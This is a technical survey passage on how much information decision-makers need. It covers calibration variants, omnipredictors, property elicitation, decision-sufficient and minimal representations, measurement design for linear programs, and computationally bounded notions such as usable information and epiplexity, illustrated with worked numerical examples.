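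Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, proposed a measure that rules out such cases. A user's *regret* is the extra loss from following the forecasts instead of the base rate of the whole sequence. The *U-calibration error* is the largest regret under any proper score with values between −1 and 1. If this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, the average regret of every user with bounded losses shrinks to zero or below, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary. They also found that, for events with two outcomes, checking only scores with a single threshold is enough to estimate the error to within a factor of two.

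Low U-calibration error is easier to achieve than low calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a randomized method whose expected U-calibration error after $T$ forecasts is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The ordinary calibration error of any method is at least of order $T^{0.528}$ in the worst case. A forecaster who says 75 per cent before rain and 25 per cent before dry weather is badly calibrated, but users never do worse with these forecasts than with a constant forecast of the base rate. Users with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75 always act correctly, and everyone else acts as they would have with a constant forecast of 50 per cent.

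However, the guarantee compares forecasts only with the base rate. A forecaster who always announces the base rate has no U-calibration error but gives no information about individual days.

Events with many possible outcomes are harder, because forecasts can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error. Full calibration requires that whenever a classifier outputs a particular list of class probabilities, the classes occur with those frequencies. The data needed to check this can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

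Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) weakened the requirement to *decision calibration* in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. For a chosen set of losses, the average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the actual average loss. This must hold for each loss in the set and each decision rule that would be optimal for some loss in the set with the same actions. The reversed forecaster fails this test when the task is to guess $Y$, because its forecasts imply an error rate of 0.25 and the actual rate is 0.75.

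Decision calibration gives users two guarantees if their loss is in the chosen set. They can calculate their average loss in advance, and the rule that is optimal for their loss according to the forecasts does at least as well as the rules designed for the other losses. The second guarantee holds because the optimal rule has the lowest calculated loss, and the calculated loss equals the actual loss for all these rules.

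When users choose among a limited number of actions, the data required grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes. Zhao and colleagues recalibrated neural networks that classified skin lesions and photographs, and their method led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that decision calibration can be computationally infeasible to achieve even with two actions. The guarantee also covers only decision rules that use the forecast, so a constant forecast of the base rates satisfies it for every loss.

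*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies how to adjust a forecaster when its users' losses are unknown. The goal is a single adjustment that does nearly as well, in every decision task, as any adjustment in a chosen class. For the class of increasing adjustments, the 1955 algorithm *Pool Adjacent Violators* achieves this. It replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of the event, then merges neighbouring forecasts until the frequencies no longer decrease as the forecasts increase.

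The result depends on the class of adjustments allowed. The reversed forecaster's forecasts of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to frequencies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the algorithm merges all four into a constant forecast of 0.5. No increasing adjustment does better, but a decreasing one, subtracting each forecast from 1, would recover all the information.

The guarantees so far don't compare the forecast with rules that use the original observation $X$. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, made this comparison for a chosen class $\mathcal C$ of rules, such as small decision trees. A forecaster $f$ is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss $L$ in a chosen set, some function $k$ turns the forecast into an action with

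$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,k(f(X)))\big] \le \min_{c \in \mathcal C}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,c(X))\big] + \delta.$$

The training method doesn't require the loss to be specified. A user can later choose an action almost as if the forecasts were true probabilities, and do nearly as well as with the best rule in $\mathcal C$ for their loss.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that *multicalibration* is enough for losses that are convex in the action and don't change too sharply. In their version, each rule $c$ must be nearly uncorrelated with $Y$ among the inputs that receive the same forecast. Consider one such group, in which the event happens with frequency $p$:

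1. Since $c(X)$ is nearly uncorrelated with $Y$, its average is nearly the same number $\bar c$ whether or not the event happens.
2. Because the loss is convex, the average loss of $c$ in the group is at least about $p\,L(1,\bar c) + (1-p)\,L(0,\bar c)$.
3. Someone who takes the action $\bar c$ throughout the group has exactly that expected loss, and the best single action for a probability of $p$ does at least as well.

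The guarantee extends to sums of a limited number of rules in $\mathcal C$. It can fail if the loss is non-convex, or if $\mathcal C$ also includes yes-or-no rules made by thresholding the original ones.

An omnipredictor for a weak class may contain no information. In the four-outcome example, suppose the rules in $\mathcal C$ can only distinguish the pair $\{x_1, x_4\}$ from the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The event has probability 0.5 in both pairs, so the constant forecast of 0.5 is an omnipredictor for $\mathcal C$ with $\delta = 0$.

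If $\mathcal C$ contains every function of $X$, the squared-distance identity implies that an omnipredictor with $\delta = 0$ for the Brier score is sufficient. The true posterior always meets this standard, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that it can't in general be learned from samples, so they compare forecasts with a limited class of rules.

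## What a single loss requires, from property elicitation to 2026

A forecaster who serves people with unknown losses may have to report the full posterior. When the loss is fixed in advance, a much smaller summary is often enough. Someone whose loss is the squared error of an estimate needs only the posterior mean, and someone who has to name the most likely label needs only that label.

### Elicited properties

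A *property* of a distribution is a value, or a list of values, calculated from it, such as its mean. A loss *elicits* a property if, for every distribution considered, reporting the property's value gives a lower expected loss than any other report. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, credit L. J. Savage (1971) with starting the study of which losses elicit the mean. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) asked more generally which properties have a loss that elicits them.

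Suppose a repair shop identifies one of three faults in a phone and must predict whether the repair will take one, two or six days. The state is the number of days, and each fault leads to a different posterior over it.

| Fault | 1 day | 2 days | 6 days | Most likely | Mean | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 6 |
| Hinge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 6 |
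| Screen | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 6 |

The 95 per cent *quantile* is the smallest number of days within which the shop finishes at least 95 per cent of such repairs. The loss that elicits a quantile at level $\tau$ adds $\tau$ for each day the prediction is too short and $1-\tau$ for each day it is too long. Raising the prediction $a$ slightly lowers the loss at a rate of $\tau$ per day with probability $P(Y>a)$, and raises it at a rate of $1-\tau$ per day with probability $P(Y \le a)$. The expected loss therefore falls until $P(Y \le a)$ reaches $\tau$. The median is the case $\tau = 0.5$, where the loss weights both errors equally.

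| Loss | What the shop must keep | Faults that may share a label |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | Most likely value | Battery and hinge |
| Squared error | Mean | Hinge and screen |
| Absolute error | Median | Battery and screen |
| Quantile loss at 95% | 95% quantile | All three |
| Log loss | Full distribution | None |

Zero-one, squared and absolute error each allow a different pair of faults to share a label. For a customer who wants a date the shop will almost certainly meet, the answer is six days whatever the fault, so the shop doesn't have to identify it.

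### Why no loss elicits the variance

Some properties have no loss that elicits them. Frongillo and Kash use a test by Kent Osband: if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must have that value too. This is because the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under the two distributions, so a report that uniquely minimizes expected loss under both also does so under the mixture.

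The variance fails this test. It is zero if $Y$ is certainly 0 or certainly 1, but an equal mixture of these two distributions has variance 0.25. A property can pass the test and still not be elicited by any loss. The mode, or most likely value, passes, but no loss elicits it for continuous quantities in general. For a finite list of labels, zero-one loss elicits the mode when there are no ties.

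One can still obtain the variance indirectly by eliciting the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$ together. The loss $(r_1 - y)^2 + (r_2 - y^2)^2$ does this because each term elicits one of the two means. The variance is then $r_2 - r_1^2$. For the hinge fault, the means are 2.2 and 8.6, so the variance is 3.76. For the screen fault, they are 2.2 and 6.6, so it is 1.76. Reporting the mean and variance of $Y$ is equivalent, since they determine the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$, and vice versa.

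The *elicitation complexity* of a property is the smallest number of values that a single loss can elicit together and that are enough to calculate the property. Lambert and colleagues introduced the idea, and Frongillo and Kash generalized it. The square of the mean, for example, fails Osband's test but has complexity one, because we can elicit the mean and then square it.

Without a restriction on the definition, every property would have complexity one, because a single real number has enough digits to encode a whole distribution. Frongillo and Kash therefore count only *identifiable* properties, for which some function $V(r,y)$ has an expected value of zero exactly when $r$ is the correct report. For the mean, $V(r,y) = y - r$ works. With this restriction, the variance has complexity two. It drops to one if the loss can use two independent outcomes from the same distribution, because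 the mean of half their squared difference is the variance.

Osband's argument also limits which distinctions a loss can require a representation to keep. An action that is optimal at two posteriors is optimal at every mixture of them. In the four-outcome example, the posterior probabilities of $Y=1$ are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If a representation can merge $x_1$ and $x_4$ without increasing the minimum expected loss, then some action is optimal at both 0.1 and 0.9. That action is also optimal at 0.4 and 0.6, so the representation can merge all four outcomes. No loss therefore requires exactly the split between the confident outcomes $\{x_1,x_4\}$ and the unsure ones $\{x_2,x_3\}$.

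### The smallest representation for one loss

Sevetlidis turned these ideas into a theorem about representations. Suppose every observation $x$ has a single optimal action $a^*(x)$. A representation $T = f(X)$ is then decision-sufficient exactly when it never merges two observations with different optimal actions. It is *minimal* when it also merges all observations with the same optimal action.

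For finitely many observations, each with positive probability, the proof takes one line of algebra. Let $\bar L(x,a)$ be the expected loss of action $a$ after $x$. If someone chooses actions by a rule $d$ that uses only $T$, their expected loss exceeds the Bayes risk with $X$ by

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\big[\bar L(x,\,d(f(x))) - \bar L(x,\,a^*(x))\big].$$

No term in the sum is negative, and a term is zero only if $d(f(x)) = a^*(x)$, so the excess is zero only if the rule takes the optimal action after every observation. Such a rule exists exactly when $f$ gives different values to any two observations with different optimal actions. With continuous data, the same result holds except on a set of observations with probability zero.

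The optimal action $a^*(X)$ is a decision-sufficient representation, and it is a function of every other decision-sufficient representation. It therefore plays the same role for one loss as the posterior does for all losses. Any two minimal representations for the same loss differ only in the labels of their values. A larger representation that adds details about $X$ is still decision-sufficient and has the same Bayes risk, but it is no longer minimal.

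Sevetlidis calls these representations "Bayes-sufficient", which is easily confused with Kolmogorov's Bayesian sufficiency. Kolmogorov requires a summary to preserve the posterior under every prior, whereas Sevetlidis fixes one distribution and one loss and requires it to preserve only the optimal action. In the four-outcome example, the two-valued $T$ is Bayes-sufficient for zero-one loss but not sufficient in Kolmogorov's sense. The two requirements coincide for log loss when there are finitely many states, all with positive prior probability.

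Mark Walsh's *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) derives the same grouping by optimal action for systems that must decide whether to act, verify or abstain. In one of its examples, a system is 90 per cent confident of the same conclusion in two situations, but in one its evidence comes from a fragile source. Acting is worth 0.50 with the clean source and −0.10 with the fragile one, while verifying is worth 0.35 in both. If the situations are equally common, a system that can use information about the source averages 0.425. A system that can use only its confidence does best by always verifying, which averages 0.35.

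The example works because the value of acting depends on more than whether the conclusion is true. If it depended only on that, a confidence of 0.90 would make the same action best in both situations.

### Allowing a small loss

Walsh also asked how much information a system must keep if it tolerates some extra expected loss. If it tolerates none, and optimal actions are unique, the minimum is the entropy of the optimal action. In the four-outcome example, guessing $Y$ requires 1 bit, while identifying $X$ requires 2.

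If it tolerates some, the problem becomes one of *rate-distortion theory*, Shannon's theory of how far one can compress data for a given level of error. The error here is the extra expected loss $d(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ after $x$. By a standard result, the random rule that uses the least information has the form

$$P(a \mid x) \;\propto\; P(a)\,e^{-\beta\, d(x,a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is how often the rule takes action $a$ overall, and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on avoiding loss.

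When guessing $Y$, choosing the less likely state adds 0.8 to the expected loss after $x_1$ or $x_4$, and 0.2 after $x_2$ or $x_3$. With $\beta \approx 3.47$, the rule chooses the less likely state one time in 17 after $x_1$ or $x_4$, and one time in three after $x_2$ or $x_3$. The error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.307, and the information needed falls from 1 bit to 0.38 bits per guess. Most of the saving comes from $x_2$ and $x_3$, where choosing the less likely state adds less to the expected loss. Approaching the limit of 0.38 bits requires encoding many guesses together.

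### Ties between actions

If several actions are optimal after an observation, a representation doesn't have to preserve all of them. Sevetlidis shows that observations may share a label exactly when at least one action is optimal for all of them. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are both optimal after one observation and only $a$ is optimal after another, the two observations can share a label because $a$ is optimal after both.

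There may then be no single minimal representation. In the four-outcome example, suppose the loss is 3 for acting when $Y=0$ and 2 for failing to act when $Y=1$. The threshold for acting is 0.6, which is also the probability that $Y=1$ after $x_3$, so both choices have an expected loss of 1.2 there. A representation can group $x_3$ with either the two lower outcomes or $x_4$. Both groupings are decision-sufficient, but neither can be computed from the other.

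Checking observations two at a time can also miss a conflict. Li and Shen give an example with three cases that a controller for a language model might face. The table shows the loss from each response.

| | Ask for clarification | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Case 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is optimal in cases 1 and 2, assisting in cases 1 and 3, and declining in cases 2 and 3. Every pair of cases shares an optimal response, but no response is optimal in all three. If the cases are equally common, a controller that can't tell them apart has an average loss of 1/3. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected losses in the three cases always add up to 1.

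The number of actions limits how large such a hidden conflict can be. Suppose there are $m$ actions and a group of cases has no common optimal action. For each action, pick one case in which it isn't optimal. The chosen cases, at most $m$ of them, have no common optimal action either. So checking pairs is enough with two actions, but with three actions one has to check triples as well. Li and Shen prove the same limit when the controller can randomize and some extra loss is acceptable in each case. If every case has a unique optimal action and no extra loss is acceptable, checking pairs is always enough.

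The fewest labels a controller needs is the size of the smallest set of actions that includes an optimal one for every case. Here, asking and declining are enough and no single action is, so the controller needs two labels. Li and Shen describe the general problem as colouring the cases so that no conflicting group is all one colour. They constructed the three-case table, and a natural-language example they found by searching did not hold up in repeated tests.

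When some loss is tolerated, pairwise checks can fail even without ties. Suppose a forecaster is scored by squared error and accepts an average extra loss of up to 0.03 within each merged group. Merging $x_2$ with $x_3$ adds 0.01, and merging $x_3$ with $x_4$ adds 0.0225, so both are acceptable, but merging all three adds 0.042, which is too much. Walsh therefore judges approximate representations by the loss within whole groups.

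### Which data a linear program needs

The same question arises when choosing which data to collect. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, answered it for *linear programs*, in which one chooses quantities $x$ to minimize the total cost $c \cdot x$ subject to linear constraints. The decision-maker knows the constraints but not the cost vector $c$, which is the state. Instead of a prior, they have a set $\mathcal C$ of possible cost vectors. They choose measurements $q_1,\dots,q_N$ in advance and learn each $c \cdot q_i$ exactly.

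This approach fixes the constraints and determines which measurements are enough to find the best solution for every possible $c$, whereas the Blackwell order compares experiments across all decision problems. A corner of the feasible region is *reachable* if it is optimal for some $c$ in $\mathcal C$. When $\mathcal C$ is open and convex, the measurements are sufficient exactly when every difference between two reachable corners is a linear combination of $q_1,\dots,q_N$.

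The follow-up paper, *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of a city that must decide where to send engineers before it builds a subway line. In a small version, every route uses the same central tunnel and then a northern, southern or coastal section. The northern and southern sections would each cost between 20 and 40 million, and the coastal one between 50 and 60 million.

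The coastal route is never the cheapest, so only two solutions are reachable. These two routes share the tunnel and differ only in whether they use the northern or southern section. The city therefore needs only one number, the difference between the northern and southern costs. If engineers can measure only one section at a time, they have to study both of those sections but can ignore the tunnel and the coast.

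To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose two cost vectors give the same measurements. Their difference is then orthogonal to every $q_i$, and so to every difference between reachable solutions. Switching from one cost vector to the other changes the cost of every reachable solution by the same amount, so the same solutions remain optimal.

Conversely, Bennouna and colleagues show that if the measurements miss any of these differences, they miss one between two neighbouring solutions that are both optimal for some possible $c$. A small change in $c$ that doesn't affect the measurements can then make either solution better. For example, if the city measures only the northern section and finds that it costs 30 million, the southern one could cost slightly more or slightly less.

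The 2025 paper proves that, under the same conditions on $\mathcal C$, measurements that always identify one optimal solution also identify all of them. Unlike in the three-case example, ties don't reduce the data needed here, because $\mathcal C$ also contains nearby cost vectors that break each tie.

Prior knowledge can replace measurements. If the city knows that the northern and southern sections cost exactly 60 million together, measuring the cost of one determines the difference between them. The 2026 paper extends the condition to such cases, requiring prior knowledge and measurements together to cover the relevant differences. At the other extreme, the 2025 paper proves that if any cost vector is possible and the measurements are insufficient, every decision rule can overspend by an arbitrarily large amount.

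Finding the relevant differences can be difficult in large problems. Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026) proved in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* that calculating $d^*$, the number of independent directions that the differences span, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even deciding whether the city needs any measurements can be this hard.

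They therefore studied a weaker requirement: all possible cost vectors with the same measurements as the actual one must have the same optimal solutions. Their method goes through $n$ example cost vectors and adds a measurement whenever the existing ones fail this test. Each new measurement covers a new relevant direction, so at most $d^*$ of the examples can lead to one. For a new cost vector from the same distribution, the probability that the measurements fail is at most of order $d^*/n$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten relevant directions and 10,000 examples, $d^*/n$ is 0.001. The efficient version needs some technical conditions on the constraints and on $\mathcal C$.

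### Adding losses one at a time

A representation used for several losses must keep every distinction that any of them requires. When optimal actions are unique, two observations may share a label only if they have the same optimal action under every loss.

In the four-outcome example, zero-one loss requires the split $\{x_1,x_2\},\{x_3,x_4\}$ because its threshold is 0.5. The 4-to-1 loss, with a threshold of 0.8, requires $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\},\{x_4\}$. Serving both requires $\{x_1,x_2\},\{x_3\},\{x_4\}$. A 1-to-4 loss assigns a loss of 1 to acting when $Y=0$ and a loss of 4 to failing to act when $Y=1$. Its threshold of 0.2 separates $x_1$ from $x_2$, so serving all three losses requires a different label for each outcome.

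The following table shows the entropy of each representation and how much decision value it keeps under each loss.

| Representation | Entropy (bits) | Zero-one loss | 4-to-1 loss | 1-to-4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1,x_2\},\{x_3,x_4\}$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\},\{x_4\}$ | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0 |
| $\{x_1,x_2\},\{x_3\},\{x_4\}$ | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| All four separate | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

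Together, the three losses require the representation to preserve the full posterior, so it is sufficient and serves every other loss. If a two-valued state has $n$ different possible posteriors, $n-1$ thresholds, one in each gap, are enough to separate them. If the posterior can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite list of yes-or-no decisions is enough, because different posteriors between neighbouring thresholds lead to the same decisions.

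### When the decision problem changes

A representation that is decision-sufficient for one loss can be worthless for another. The three-label representation in the table is decision-sufficient for zero-one and 4-to-1 loss but has no value under the 1-to-4 loss. Under that loss, someone who can't tell $x_1$ from $x_2$ does best by always acting, as they would with no observation.

Changing the prior can have the same effect. If the prior probability of $Y=1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, guessing $Y$ from the two-valued $T$ is no better than always guessing 0, because both have an error rate of 0.2 (the rate for $T$ is calculated in the first section).

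A new action can also make $T$ worthless, as in the bet from the section on Le Cam's measure, where a person could abstain for a payoff of 0.75 instead of guessing and getting 1 if right.

Removing an action can also make a representation lose decision value. In the same bet, the minimal representation is $\{x_1\},\{x_2,x_3\},\{x_4\}$, because abstaining is best after both $x_2$ and $x_3$. If abstaining is no longer allowed, the person has to guess and needs to tell $x_2$ from $x_3$. Their error rate with this representation is 0.30, compared with 0.25 with $X$.

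In the subway example, a new estimate could have a similar effect. If the coastal section might cost as little as 25 million, the coastal route could be the best one. The difference between the northern and southern costs is then no longer enough to identify the best route, and the city has to send engineers out again.

Small changes don't alter the best action if it is better than the alternatives by a wide enough margin. When guessing $Y$ with equally likely states, the margin is 0.8 after $x_1$ or $x_4$ and 0.2 after $x_2$ or $x_3$. If every action's expected loss changes by less than 0.1 after each observation, the best guesses stay the same and $T$ remains decision-sufficient.

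Walsh restricts his result to single decisions because information that doesn't affect the current action may be useful later, as with the controllers described earlier. For example, a system may still need to remember a claim's source even if it would verify the claim regardless of who made it, so that it can trust that source less if the claim turns out to be false.

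## Information that a bounded decision-maker can use, from 2020

In all the results so far, a representation's value depends on the best rule that anyone could apply to it, however long that rule takes to compute. To see why computing time matters, suppose a sender attaches random digits to the label of the outcome in the four-outcome example, then encrypts the result with a public-key cipher. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a cipher, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it quickly. The random digits prevent an eavesdropper from identifying the label by encrypting all four labels and comparing the results.

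The ciphertext still determines the label, and the random digits are independent of the state, so the posterior is the same given either the ciphertext or the label. The ciphertext is therefore sufficient, and by Blackwell's theorem it is as useful as the label for every decision problem. But under the 4-to-1 loss, only someone who can decrypt it reaches the Bayes risk of 0.375. Anyone else has an expected loss of about 0.5, as they would with no observation.

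The theorem still holds, because the Bayes risk is a minimum over all rules, including one that tries every possible key. But real agents don't satisfy its assumption that they can apply any rule to a representation, however much computation the rule requires.

### Usable information

One way to drop this assumption is to fix the set of rules an agent can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, did this for prediction. Their *predictive family* $\mathcal V$ is a set of predictors, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain size. Each predictor $f$ turns an observation $x$ into a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the state, and also has a forecast $f[\varnothing]$ for when there is no observation. The *usable information* that $X$ has about $Y$, which Xu and colleagues call $\mathcal V$-information, is

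$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

where "inf" means the lowest value that predictors in $\mathcal V$ reach or approach. This is the decision value of $X$ under log loss when the agent may use only rules from $\mathcal V$.

If $\mathcal V$ contains every predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains linear predictors whose errors follow a normal distribution with variance one half, it equals the reduction in mean squared error from using $X$. Xu and colleagues require that an agent can ignore the observation, which means that for any distribution a predictor in $\mathcal V$ can output, some predictor in $\mathcal V$ must output it whatever the input. This ensures that usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges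 for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for a single example, when a model would have predicted that example better without the input.

A restricted family can also make an observation look too informative. Suppose the only forecasts allowed for a fair coin toss are 0.1 and 0.9, and $X$ reveals the result. The lowest expected loss is 1.737 bits without $X$ and 0.152 bits with it. $X$ therefore has 1.585 bits of usable information about a toss whose entropy is only 1 bit, because the forecasts this family allows are so poor without $X$.

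Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as images. Usable information is more practical because one can estimate it by training predictors from $\mathcal V$ on samples. Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the estimation error, which typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

### Why processing can add usable information

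For mutual information, the *data-processing inequality* states that $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any function $t$. Anyone who has $X$ can compute $t(X)$, so replacing $X$ with $t(X)$ can't add information. The inequality can fail for usable information. To use a predictor $f$ that takes $t(X)$ as input when given only $X$, the agent needs the combined rule $f(t(\cdot))$. If $\mathcal V$ contains $f$ but not the combined rule, processing the data first can increase usable information. If $\mathcal V$ contains the combined rule for every $f$ in it, the agent can do the processing itself and the inequality holds. In an extreme case, decryption can raise the usable information from almost nothing to all the information in the message.

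A small example needs no cryptography. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits, written as $1$ and $-1$, and let $Y = AB$. This is the exclusive-or of the two bits, since the product is $-1$ exactly when they differ. A linear predictor $a_0 + a_1A + a_2B$ has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb E\big[(AB - a_0 - a_1A - a_2B)^2\big] = 1 + a_0^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2,$$

because all the cross terms average to zero. The best choice is to set every coefficient to zero, which ignores both bits. Logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, likewise does best by always reporting 0.5. But if someone supplies the product $AB$ as a third input, either kind of predictor can predict $Y$ perfectly. For logistic regression, the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

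The two bits can still be useful for some decisions based on a linear score. Suppose the task is to guess $Y$ under zero-one loss, and the agent guesses $1$ only if $A + B > 1$.

| $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The guess is wrong a quarter of the time with the bits and half the time without them. If an agent can use any rule, an observation that doesn't lower its log loss is worthless for every decision. That doesn't follow when the agent's rules are restricted, so a measure based on log loss can miss decision value.

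Xu and colleagues argue that processing of this kind is the purpose of representation learning. No function of an image's pixels can have more mutual information with its label than the pixels do, but the right features let a simple classifier predict the label. They also applied the measure to videos of digits moving in a predictable way, where all pairs of frames have the same mutual information. A neural network still predicted a frame better from a nearby frame than from a distant one, and this difference was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

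Processing can also make data harder to use, even when it keeps a sufficient statistic. *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* (2014) describes models in which the averages of certain functions of the data are sufficient for the unknown parameters. A fast algorithm can estimate the parameters from the full data, but under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, no fast algorithm can estimate them from the averages alone.

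This result limits Halmos and Savage's argument that someone with a sufficient statistic can generate artificial data and use those instead. If one could generate the data quickly in these models, one could run the fast algorithm on them. Generating the artificial data must therefore take too long.

### The best representation for a class of predictors

If usable information depends on the predictor, the best representation does too. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) describes a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice chooses a task and a predictive family $\mathcal V$. Bob trains an encoder that turns each input $X$ into a representation $Z$. Alice then picks any classifier from $\mathcal V$ that has the lowest loss on her training data.

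Bob's first aim is to make $Z$ *$\mathcal V$-sufficient*, meaning it has as much usable information about the label as any representation can. Some classifier in $\mathcal V$ then achieves the lowest possible expected loss. In the exclusive-or example, the pair $(A,B)$ is sufficient in the classical sense but not $\mathcal V$-sufficient when $\mathcal V$ is logistic regression. The product $AB$ is sufficient in both senses.

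But Alice might not pick the right classifier, because others in $\mathcal V$ may fit her training data equally well and do badly on new examples. Bob's second aim is therefore to prevent classifiers in $\mathcal V$ from telling apart examples with the same label. Suppose the task is to distinguish cats from dogs, and someone marks some of the dog photographs at random. If a classifier in $\mathcal V$ can learn from $Z$ which dogs have a mark, it can also memorize individual training examples. The *decodable information bottleneck* trains the encoder to minimize

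$$-I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) + \beta\, I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to \text{random marks within each class}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second aim. The ordinary information bottleneck instead penalizes all information about the input, whether or not Alice's classifiers could use it. It also treats any reversible scrambling of $Z$ as equally good.

Dubois and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and $Z$ meets both aims exactly, every classifier Alice might pick achieves the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem doesn't cover cases like the four-outcome example, where the label remains uncertain after the observation.

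In their image classification experiments, Bob did best when he trained his encoder for the same family of classifiers that Alice used. If he trained it for larger networks than hers, her classifier often couldn't separate the classes. The table shows Alice's log loss on CIFAR-10 test images (lower is better). For the worst case, Dubois and colleagues searched for a classifier that fit the training data but did as badly as possible on the test images.

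| How Bob trained the encoder | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against memorizing | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off units | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Bottleneck for a smaller family than Alice's | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Bottleneck for a larger family | 1.74 | 1.94 |
| Bottleneck for Alice's own family | 1.38 | 1.41 |

In theory, protecting against a larger family should work as well as protecting against Alice's own, but it is harder with limited data. The experiment was also designed to resemble the game. In ordinary training, the method did slightly worse than dropout.

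The theory puts no limit on the encoder's computing power. An ideal encoder could work out the label and pass it on, leaving Alice with nothing to do. The method therefore describes how to divide the work well between encoder and classifier, but not how to reduce the total computation.

### Epiplexity

Limiting how long a predictor takes to run doesn't limit how long it takes to find. Suppose the sender in the encryption example always uses the same key. The family of all fast predictors then includes one with the private key built in, so the ciphertext counts as fully usable for this family, although nobody without the key could find that predictor in a reasonable time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this general objection to usable information. They also object that it measures how predictable the data are rather than how much a model must learn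 to predict them.

They propose a measure of what there is to learn, which they call *epiplexity*. It is based on the idea of describing data in two parts, first a model and then whatever the model leaves unpredictable. Let $X$ be a whole data set, and let $\mathcal P_T$ be the programs that can calculate the probability of any possible data set, and draw samples, within a time limit $T$. Write $|P|$ for the length of a program in bits. The best program is

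$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal P_T} \Big\{\, |P| + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}.$$

Its length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity $S_T(X)$, and the remaining term, $H_T(X) = \mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the *time-bounded entropy*.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and a program that uses this fact is 10 bits longer than one that treats the coin as fair. For 1,000 tosses, the longer program reduces the second part of the description from 1,000 bits to about 722, so the extra 10 bits are worthwhile and count towards the epiplexity. For 10 tosses, it saves less than 3 bits, so the best program treats the coin as fair. Larger data sets usually have higher epiplexity for this reason.

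An older version of the idea, in *Meaningful Information*, sets no time limit. There, a model is a sufficient statistic for a particular string of data if describing the model, and then the data given the model, takes no more bits than the shortest description of the data. But this definition treats the output of a pseudorandom generator as simple, because a short program and a short seed reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, such output has almost the highest possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. If a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but for an observer who can't break the generator, it contains nearly a million bits of noise.

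A deterministic calculation can increase time-bounded entropy but not Shannon entropy. Time-bounded entropy also depends on the order of the data. If $Y$ is easy to compute from $X$ but $X$ is hard to recover from $Y$, predicting $X$ first and then $Y$ leaves less uncertainty than the reverse.

Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. A more rigorous estimate adds up the differences between a student network and the teacher that generates its training data, but takes two to ten times as long.

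One experiment used *cellular automata*, rows of cells that switch on or off according to fixed rules. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. One rule produced simple patterns that the networks learned almost at once, and another produced apparent noise from which they learned nothing. A third, rule 54, produced partly predictable patterns, and the networks kept improving throughout training. Only rule 54 gave high epiplexity, although all three rules are equally short.

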